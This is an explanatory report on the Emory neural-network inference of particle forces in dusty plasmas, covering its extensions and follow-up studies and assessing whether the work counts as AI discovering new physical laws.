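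The Emory equation has no random term because random kicks had little effect on the moving spheres. In cells, randomness is a large part of the motion, so even a perfect model could have a low R². Jouneau and colleagues instead simulated cells with the inferred forces and compared them with the cells in the experiment on where they spent their time, how fast they moved, how long they stayed on an island and how they rearranged themselves.

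### Delays and memory

An animal may respond to where its neighbour was a moment ago. If the delay τ is short, the force at time t is approximately:

f(ρ(t − τ)) ≈ f(ρ(t)) − τ f′(ρ) dρ/dt

Here f′ is the slope of the force curve. The last term depends on how quickly the two individuals approach each other, which the Emory pair network cannot represent because it has no velocity input. Researchers could add the relative velocity or some past positions as inputs. The pair and drag terms would then both depend on velocity, and training would find it harder to tell them apart. (This argument is not in the paper.)

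Jouneau and colleagues' pair force has one part that depends on the separation between the cells and another that depends on their relative velocity, as friction does. For the cancerous cells, the second part had the opposite sign to friction.

Some interactions depend on a much longer history. *Interactions from memory footprints* (2026) describes model cells that leave a trail and respond to the trails around them. Two cells with the same settings affect each other equally, but cells that deposit or respond to the trail differently can interact non-reciprocally. The cells' present positions alone do not determine the force, so the trail would also have to be an input.

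### Interactions that are not between pairs

The evidence from cells is fairly encouraging for a model based on pairwise interactions. Jouneau and colleagues tested whether two cells close together affect a third differently from the sum of their separate effects. They found no significant difference in the non-cancerous cell line. In the cancerous line, two cells together repelled the third less strongly than the sum, but correcting for this did not significantly improve the simulations. However, the cells moved along a straight path, and the researchers do not rule out larger effects in two or three dimensions, where cells touch more neighbours.

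Flocks may be less suitable for this method. Shu and colleagues cite a 2008 field study by Ballerini and others, which found that birds respond to a certain number of nearest neighbours, regardless of distance. The influence of one bird on another then depends on how many others are closer, so no function of the pair alone can describe it. Shu and colleagues also note that sound waves scattered between levitated particles produce forces that depend on many particles at once.

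### An independent check

In the plasma, the team compared a mass from the pair forces with a mass from drag. Colloids allow a similar test. If the forces between two particles are equal and opposite, the ratio of their responses gives the ratio of their drag coefficients:

f₁₂ / f₂₁ = ζ₂ / ζ₁

Here ζ is a particle's drag coefficient. In a liquid, it is proportional to the diameter, which a microscope can measure. The random motion of a single particle gives another estimate. (This version of the test is not from the paper.)

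The test does not work for cells and birds, because there is no reason to expect two cells or two birds to respond equally to each other at any distance. Researchers can still test whether a force law holds in a new situation. Jouneau and colleagues found that the pair interactions in groups of three cells were almost identical to those from an earlier experiment with two cells on two islands. The Emory team did not report such a test.

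### Larger groups

Computing time grows with the number of pairs. The table compares the 15-sphere experiment with a cloud of 2,000 spheres, for recordings of equal length. The training time of two to three hours is assumed to apply to 15 spheres. The input array is the largest table of positions, heights and labels prepared before training in the published method. All the figures except the training time for 15 spheres were calculated for this report.

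| | 15 spheres | 2,000 spheres, all pairs | 2,000 spheres, 20 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair forces at each moment | 210 | 4 million | 40,000 |
| Training time on the same desktop | 2–3 hours | 4–6.5 years | 16–24 days |
| Size of the input array | 0.5 GB | 9.5 TB | 0.1 TB |

Shorter recordings would reduce these costs, because 2,000 spheres provide as many measured accelerations in 0.4 seconds as 15 spheres do in 49.4 seconds.

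Leaving out distant pairs works best when the force weakens quickly with distance, as the screened Coulomb force does. The flow around a particle pushed through open water weakens more slowly, in inverse proportion to distance. In a flat layer of such particles, the number of neighbours at a given distance grows as fast as the effect of each one shrinks, so the distant neighbours together can matter as much as the near ones.

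Mistaken identities, the harder problem according to Yu and colleagues, would also become much more frequent. Suppose the tracking program makes one mistake in 10,000 laser sweeps with 15 spheres, and that mistakes are proportional to the number of close encounters. With 2,000 spheres in the same area, it would make about two mistakes per sweep. If the cloud spread out to keep the same density, the program would still make one mistake about every 0.4 seconds (also calculated here). A sphere's average height over the whole recording would then be of little use as a label.

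### Public code and data

Other researchers can repeat the published analysis before adapting it, using the code and particle tracks in the team's public GitHub repository, *many-body-force-infer*. The code uses TensorFlow, a free machine-learning library. To adapt it to a colloid, researchers would have to replace acceleration with velocity as the target, remove the drag network and choose new inputs for the other two networks.

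Yu suggests switching the plasma on and off at regular intervals and giving the networks one more input, the phase of this cycle. The networks might then show how the charge on a sphere builds up and drains away, which calculations suggest takes about a millisecond. A similar input could represent any regular change in another system, such as a colloid in an alternating field.

### The melting of small clusters

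The closest follow-up is the 2026 study of melting clusters by Zhicheng Shu, Wei-Chih Li, Yu and Burton. They filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 nearly identical spheres, with labelled diameters of 10.55 or 12.8 µm, at pressures of 0.5 to 1.0 pascals. Bursts broke up the clusters every few tens of seconds, and gas drag then slowed the spheres until they formed a cluster again.

The team analysed the three-sphere cluster most closely. Before it melted, the triangle of spheres grew and shrank 7.42 times per second, a motion called the breathing mode. The cluster also bobbed up and down 14.57 times per second, almost twice as fast. A sphere has more charge when it is lower, so the bobbing alternately strengthens and weakens the repulsion between the spheres. When this happens at about twice the breathing frequency, the breathing motion can grow, much as shaking a dish of water vertically produces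 waves at half the shaking frequency.

This effect, called parametric resonance, does not require non-reciprocal forces. But with ion wakes, the breathing also drives the bobbing, because the wakes pull the cluster down harder when its spheres are close together. Shu and colleagues describe the feedback with two equations:

ẍ₁ + ω₁²(1 + εx₂)x₁ + γẋ₁ = 0

ẍ₂ + ω₂²x₂ + γẋ₂ = a cos(ω₂t) + f₁x₁ + f₂x₁²

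Here x₁ is the size of the breathing motion and x₂ is the height of the cluster. ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the two motions, and γ is the drag coefficient. The number ε sets how strongly height affects the breathing, and a is the strength of a steady outside drive. The last two terms are the force from the wakes. When x₁ oscillates at ω₁, its square oscillates at 2ω₁, which is close to the natural frequency of the bobbing and so drives the bobbing efficiently. Stronger bobbing then amplifies the breathing. In this model, the growth rate increases with the square of the breathing amplitude, which explains why the melting is so sudden.

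The other wake term, f₁x₁, pushes the cluster up and down at the breathing frequency. The team found a matching peak in the vertical motion, at about half the main bobbing frequency, in the experiment and in simulations with wakes, but not in simulations without them. Clusters simulated without wakes could still melt, but only with so much random noise that the spheres bobbed more than the real ones did.

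The 18-sphere cluster melted less violently and did not show the extra peak. Its inner and outer spheres moved in opposite directions, so they did not all come together at once, and the downward force did not vary with the breathing. Feedback through the wakes therefore did not cause this cluster to melt.

Shu and colleagues cite the neural network's result and reuse the simulation code from the PNAS paper, but they chose the wake's position and charge by hand instead of using the forces the network inferred. The network infers only horizontal forces, so it could not have provided the vertical force on which the feedback depends. Their results therefore support the importance of ion wakes but don't test the network's force curves. The tracks are public on Zenodo, and the melted periods, when the spheres move past one another, might be suitable for training the network.

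### Shared data for dusty plasmas

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a shared dataset called DustNET. They modelled it on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs that helped advance image recognition in the 2010s. DustNET would combine experimental measurements, simulations and synthetic data generated by AI. Planned sources include dusty plasmas in magnetic fields, fusion devices and microgravity, as well as dust near the Sun and on the Moon.

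Almost every laboratory experiment on dusty plasma produces images, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting the collection with existing data sets. They also propose using the collection to train a general AI model, called DUST-MAP, on several types of data.

The Emory method needs long three-dimensional tracks that each follow a single particle, along with the gas pressure and the particle sizes, so images alone would not be enough. Synthetic data could help train tracking programs, but tracks simulated from a known force law cannot reveal a force that the law leaves out. DustNET would be most useful here if laboratories contributed tracks from different chambers, because physicists could then test whether the charge exponent varies in the same way elsewhere.

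### The Genesis Mission award

On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 first-phase awards in its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. Burton and Nemenman lead one of the selected projects, according to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026). Their team includes Anatoly Spitkovsky, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, and Ammar Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

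Burton says the team is now building on the dusty plasma study. They want to develop an AI tool that can analyse systems ranging from 2,000 particles in a laboratory to plasma in space hit by shock waves from exploding stars. Nemenman describes the final goal as an equivalent of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing each molecule.

This will require more than enlarging the existing network. Yu expects that adding up the forces between pairs of particles will be inaccurate for clouds of thousands of particles, whose combined charge is large enough to change the plasma around them. He suggests graph neural networks as one way to model this effect. In space, nobody can track the particles individually, so a model would have to use averages such as density and flow. First-phase awards are meant to identify promising approaches, and the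 announcement includes no results from the project.

### Use on living systems

No one appears to have published an application of the Emory network to cells, animals or any other living system. In 2025, Emory University reported that Nemenman planned to teach students at the Konstanz School of Collective Behavior in Germany how to use AI to infer the physics of collective motion in living systems.

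Other groups have studied similar questions with their own methods. Like the work on breast cells, the study of starfish embryos inferred non-reciprocal forces from the tracks of living organisms. The researchers then varied the forces in a model, from equal and opposite to the values inferred from the embryos, to see how non-reciprocity affected the group. In *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics*, de Silva, Zhong and Greene (2026) also infer the forces between individuals together with those from the environment, without choosing a formula for the interaction in advance. They tested their method on standard models of collective motion, including some in which individuals align with their neighbours.

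## Judging the claim that AI discovered new physical laws

Emory University presented the study as one of the few in which AI had found new physical laws, and many news reports repeated this. The paper makes a weaker claim. How far either claim is justified depends on what physicists already knew and which parts of the work the network did.

### From preprint to prize

Yu and colleagues posted three versions of the paper online before PNAS published it, and changed the title with the third.

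| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | First preprint, *Learning force laws in many-body systems* |
| 10 September 2024 | Second version, with the same title |
| 9 April 2025 | Third version, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* |
| 31 July 2025 | Publication in PNAS |
| 21 February 2026 | The website SciTechDaily reruns the university's press release |
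| 10 March 2026 | The National Academy of Sciences announces the Cozzarelli Prize |
| April 2026 | Fresh wave of news coverage |
| 12 May 2026 | Emory University reports the prize |

The preprint was already two and a half years old in April 2026, though readers who saw the story then could easily have taken it for a new result. The renewed coverage had begun by February with *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in the Fourth State of Matter* (Clark, 2026), a lightly reworded copy of the university's July 2025 account.

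The Cozzarelli Prize goes each year to six papers in PNAS, one for each branch of science that the academy covers. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2026), the journal's editorial board chose the winners from more than 3,600 research articles for their excellence and originality. The prize shows that the editors thought highly of the paper, but it does not mean that anyone had repeated the experiment.

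### What the physicists, the university and the paper claimed

In Emory University's account, Burton said, "We showed that we can use AI to discover new physics." Nemenman said that the team could describe the forces "with an accuracy of more than 99%", a figure that measures the fit to the total acceleration, not to each separate force. The university went further and described the work as using AI "to discover new physical laws governing the natural world". Emory News' *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) repeats that phrase. In July 2026, the university's provost, Badia Ahad, credited the two physicists' research with "uncovering new physical laws".

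Burton's statement is close to the paper's own wording, since the abstract of the April 2025 version mentions an ability to "identify new physics from experimental data". The university's statement departs from the paper's wording. In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues call the ability to go beyond intuition "an essential first step in discovering new scientific laws from experiments", which makes discovering the laws a later step. The academy is similarly careful in its summary, writing only that machine learning "could help develop physical laws".

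The team's claims became more cautious between versions. In an early version of the preprint, the team called the variation in screening length a "surprising result" and suggested that particle size affects the plasma's screening in "new, unexpected ways". In later versions, they explained that ion wakes can produce an "apparent dependence on particle size" when physicists fit the screened Coulomb formula. They also took the simulation test in the early version as a sign that the departures from OML theory "are real", but in April 2025 they described the departures as "likely real".

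The claim about charge changed the most. In 2023, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems* announced a "new scaling law". This was a law in the ordinary sense, a short formula that other laboratories could test. The published paper replaced it with a range of exponents and gave no formula to predict which exponent a given plasma will have.

### Errors in the coverage

Theorists had modelled ion wakes since the mid-1990s, and experimenters had shown with lasers that the resulting forces between particles are unequal, or non-reciprocal. Yu and colleagues wrote that they had "verified theoretical predictions of non-reciprocal and attractive forces". Some reports nevertheless gave the impression that non-reciprocal forces were a new idea. *Scientists have trained a neural network to discover new laws of physics*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, states that physicists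 had suggested such forces but never modelled them clearly.

The number of particles also grew in the retelling. The university's account refers to tracking "individual particles", Clark's version for SciTechDaily has "dozens", and dev.ua has "thousands of tiny particles". Each recording the team used to measure the forces contained between 9 and 18 particles. The almost 150,000 positions in the 15-particle recording all belong to the same 15 particles.

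dev.ua also describes dusty plasma as a hot gas. Only the electrons in the Emory chamber were hot. The ions and the neutral argon, which made up nearly all of the gas, were not far above room temperature, and the plastic spheres would not have survived in a gas as hot as the electrons.

Kirhat (2025), in *AI Identified A New Kind Of Plasma Physics*, a post on a personal blog, states that the model "actually discovered new physics on its own". This contradicts the university's press release, according to which human experts have to design the network's structure and interpret and validate the results. Kirhat also writes that the charge between two particles depends on their sizes as well as the distance between them. But charge is a property of each particle, and the study found that how quickly the force between two particles weakens with distance varies with their size.

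A less obvious error is in the press release itself, which states that the researchers "verified their findings through experiments". The experimental checks used the same recordings as the training, and nobody measured the charges on these spheres by another method. The phrase wrongly suggests that a new experiment confirmed a prediction made by the network.

### Who did what

Yu and Burton ran the experiments, and all four physicists worked on the theory of the model. Yu wrote the code, and Abdelaleem reviewed it. The table separates their decisions from what the computer worked out from the data:

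| Step | Decided by people | Worked out from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Mixture of sizes, magnet, gas pressure | |
| Equation of motion | Pair forces, environmental force and drag add up | |
| Symmetries | Pair forces do not depend on where in the horizontal plane a pair is, but can depend on height | |
| Inputs | Separation, heights, average height as a label for size | |
| Training | Loss function, window length, network size | Shape of the pair force, map of the environmental force, drag coefficient for each sphere |
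| Reading the curves | Which spheres and heights to compare | Force at each separation |
| Charge and screening | Screened Coulomb formula, known average mass of the largest spheres | Best-fitting masses, charges and screening lengths |
| Interpretation | Comparison with OML theory, explanation by ion wakes | |

The neural network produced the force curves. The charges and screening lengths came from a least-squares fit, a method astronomers were using in the early nineteenth century. A headline that credits AI with correcting the theory of charging also gives it credit for this fit and for the physicists' decision to compare the result with OML theory.

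The network's contribution was still substantial. Without it, the physicists could have listed the pair force in a table, with one entry for each combination of inputs. Even with only ten steps for each of the five inputs, the table would have 100,000 entries, and most of those combinations would rarely or never occur in a recording. The pair network represents the same relationship with 2,337 adjustable numbers and fills the gaps smoothly (this comparison is not in the paper). The physicists also didn't have to guess in advance how the force would change at the edge of the sheath or where repulsion would turn into attraction.

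Many of the physicists' decisions limited what the network could find. They assumed that forces act between pairs of spheres, so it could not have discovered a force that depends on three spheres at once. If they had also built in Newton's third law, it could not have found the nonreciprocal forces that made the headlines.

### Reasons to call it a discovery

The team trained the network without assuming a formula for the force, whereas in a routine measurement the experimenter knows the form of the law and adjusts one or two constants. The network could have produced almost any smooth force curve, but it learned a force that is repulsive at some heights and attractive at others, as the theory of ion wakes predicts. This is good evidence that the method can find structure its designers did not specify, even though in this case they knew what to expect.

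The findings about charge and screening were less expected. In the early preprint, Yu and colleagues explained that the charge exponent surprised them because it disagreed with the standard theory, OML. Their spheres were much smaller than the screening length and ions rarely collided with gas atoms, and OML theory "should be the most accurate" under these conditions.

Abdelaleem makes a more general argument in *Physics-Tailored Machine Learning*, on his website, that when such a model disagrees with theory, "it is telling you something real". The idea is that a network with the right physics built in has little freedom to fit spurious effects, so a disagreement must come from nature.

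In the team's own simulation, the fitted screening lengths disagreed with theory even though the simulation was built to follow it. The disagreement had a physical cause, the simulated ion wakes, but a physicist who treated the fitted values as the true screening lengths would have been wrong. A disagreement with theory can therefore come from the plasma, the network or the formula used to interpret the network, and finding out which takes further work.

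Surprise is also a poor guide to novelty, because it depends on what the observer expected. Experiments in 2001 and 2010 had already given exponents well above 1/3, though for particles at different heights. And once the team had considered how wakes affect the fit, they could expect it to produce the variation in screening length. Nobody had previously compared individual particles of different sizes at the same height. That comparison is the study's best claim to a discovery, and its validity depends on how well the network separated the effects of size and height.

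### Reasons to call it a measurement

The study did not produce a new equation. The early version of the preprint states that "compact and precise mathematical expressions" for the interactions of dust particles do not exist. This implies a fairly strict standard for what counts as a law, and no expression for these interactions meets it yet. In July 2026, Emory News quoted Nemenman describing an equivalent of the ideal gas law as the "ultimate goal" of the follow-up project, so the search for a compact law continues.

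A trained network also cannot be carried from one plasma to another as a law can. Newton's law of gravitation has one constant, G, which is the same for an apple and for Jupiter. The Emory networks have thousands of constants, which are valid for one recording. To get closer to a law, physicists could replace the average heights with masses, add the pressure and radio-frequency power as inputs, and train one network on many experiments. It would then have to predict the forces in a plasma that it had not seen. (This test is a suggestion made here, not in the paper.)

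The physicists often describe the work as measurement. In the paper's abstract, they credit the model with "precise measurements of particle charge and screening length". In the 2022 study, Yu and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the same two quantities for spheres almost at rest, and called the results "non-contact measurements". In a conference talk, *Using machine learning to turn particles into probes in dusty plasmas*, Yu and Nemenman treated each sphere as a probe of the plasma around it, much as a thermometer probes temperature. However, they listed the findings as "discoveries" in the talk's abstract.

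The two descriptions are compatible, because a measurement can be a discovery. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was advancing 38 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He found this excess by subtracting everything Newton's theory could explain, and he had no new law to explain the rest. Albert Einstein explained it in 1915 with the general theory of relativity, but few historians would deny that Le Verrier had already made a discovery.

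No other laboratory has yet repeated the Emory measurement of charge at equal heights. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit became a serious problem for Newton's theory because it persisted when Simon Newcomb repeated the analysis in 1882. He found an excess of 43 seconds of arc, close to the modern value.

Before anyone fits a formula to them, the network's curves show that the force between two small spheres falls more steeply with distance than the force between two large ones. The physicists fit an old formula to convert this difference in steepness into a difference in screening length, but the formula does not match the curves exactly. A sceptic can object that the departures from theory appear only after this fit, and for the screening length the objection is serious enough to make the interpretation doubtful.

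The formula for screening has only a modest effect on the calculated charge. At a separation of 0.3 mm, screening weakens the force by 3% if the screening length is 1.2 mm, and by 17% if it is 0.4 mm. If a physicist ignored screening and used Coulomb's law to calculate the charges of a large pair and a small pair at that distance, the ratio of the two charges would be off by about 9%. In the 18-sphere experiment, the difference between the fitted exponent of 0.80 and the OML value of 1/3 corresponds to a 53% difference in that ratio. This comparison is the report's own and uses screening lengths from the 15-sphere experiment. An imperfect screening formula could not explain so large a gap. If the high exponent is wrong, the error is more likely to be in the forces that the network inferred.

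It is therefore more accurate to say that the network measured forces than that it discovered new physical laws. If other experiments confirm the departures from theory, those can fairly be called discoveries, but not new physical laws.

### Whether the network is a black box

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Burton rejects the term for the Emory method, saying "we understand how and why it works."

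This is true of the model's overall structure. Each of the three networks represents a quantity that physicists already use, and each has few enough inputs for a person to vary one at a time and plot the result. If the drag coefficient came out negative, or if two spheres attracted each other strongly from opposite sides of the cloud, a physicist would notice at once. In a single large network that converted all the positions directly into accelerations, the same mistake could go unnoticed despite a good score.

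The weights inside each network, however, have no physical meaning, and no unit stands for the ion wake or the edge of the sheath. When Yu accidentally used a different nonlinear function in two of the networks, for example, the internal calculation changed but the results were not noticeably worse. Engineers call this type of model a grey box because people specify its structure and leave some of the parts to be fitted.

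Knowing what each output means also doesn't establish that it is correct. The model's diagram and weights would not show errors that cancel between terms, or a failure to separate size from height, so the physicists have to look for these faults from outside the model.

Burton's "why" is also limited because the team can explain why the method recovers forces from motion, but not why the charge exponent in the experiments rose with gas pressure. That would require a theory of how the particles become charged, which even a transparent model of the forces does not provide.

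### Other discoveries credited to AI

Two facts help in comparing the Emory study with other results: what was unknown beforehand, and who framed the question.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), which Yu and colleagues cite, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues worked on a problem with a known answer. They trained a graph neural network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They then turned the learned force into an equation using symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits. The equation was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also inferred the masses of the bodies.

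Physicists had known that law for more than three centuries. To let the network find it, Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that the force looks the same from every place and direction. The same method would not have worked unchanged in the dusty plasma, where the horizontal forces in a pair can be unequal and depend on height. The Emory study produced new measurements but no compact law. But researchers could apply symbolic regression to the Emory force curves, and a short formula that fitted all five experiments would greatly strengthen the claim to a law.

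A February 2026 result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, involved a general-purpose language model, which takes written instructions and has no built-in equation of motion. Physicists had usually assumed that a certain type of gluon collision has an amplitude, the number from which they calculate a probability, of zero in the simplest approximation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that the usual argument fails for some special arrangements of the particles' momenta. They worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model found a proof, which the physicists checked.

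Here too, people framed the question and did the first calculations. The language model then supplied the unknown general formula in closed form, which the Emory network could not do for the forces between dust particles. But the formula follows from an existing theory and applies to momenta that real particles in ordinary space-time do not have, so it adds to what physicists know about the mathematics of that theory and does not describe a new observation. The Emory network had the advantage of learning from a real plasma for which no complete theory exists.

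The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are the clearest cases of AI finding something unknown. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. Mathematicians had posed this problem about how sharply waves can focus in 1991 but had not found a proof. The next day, the proof was also in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every logical step. No program can check a charge exponent this way, and confirming one requires another plasma chamber, or at least another analysis of the recordings.

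The comparison also shows that the word "AI" covers very different systems. The three Emory networks together have 3,316 adjustable numbers and can only calculate forces from positions. They cannot read the literature on dusty plasmas, notice that a result contradicts it, or propose an explanation. The language models can do all of these things to some degree, and a reader who thinks the Emory headlines describe such a system will credit the network with the physicists' work.

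Nemenman said in July 2025 that, despite all the talk of AI revolutionising science, there were "very few examples" of an AI system directly finding something fundamentally new. Clark's article repeated the remark in February 2026 without indicating its age. By autumn 2026 the remark was out of date for mathematics, where AI systems had settled several famous problems. The dusty plasma study is a less direct example than those proofs, because the network's force curves challenged existing theory only after four physicists had fitted and interpreted them.
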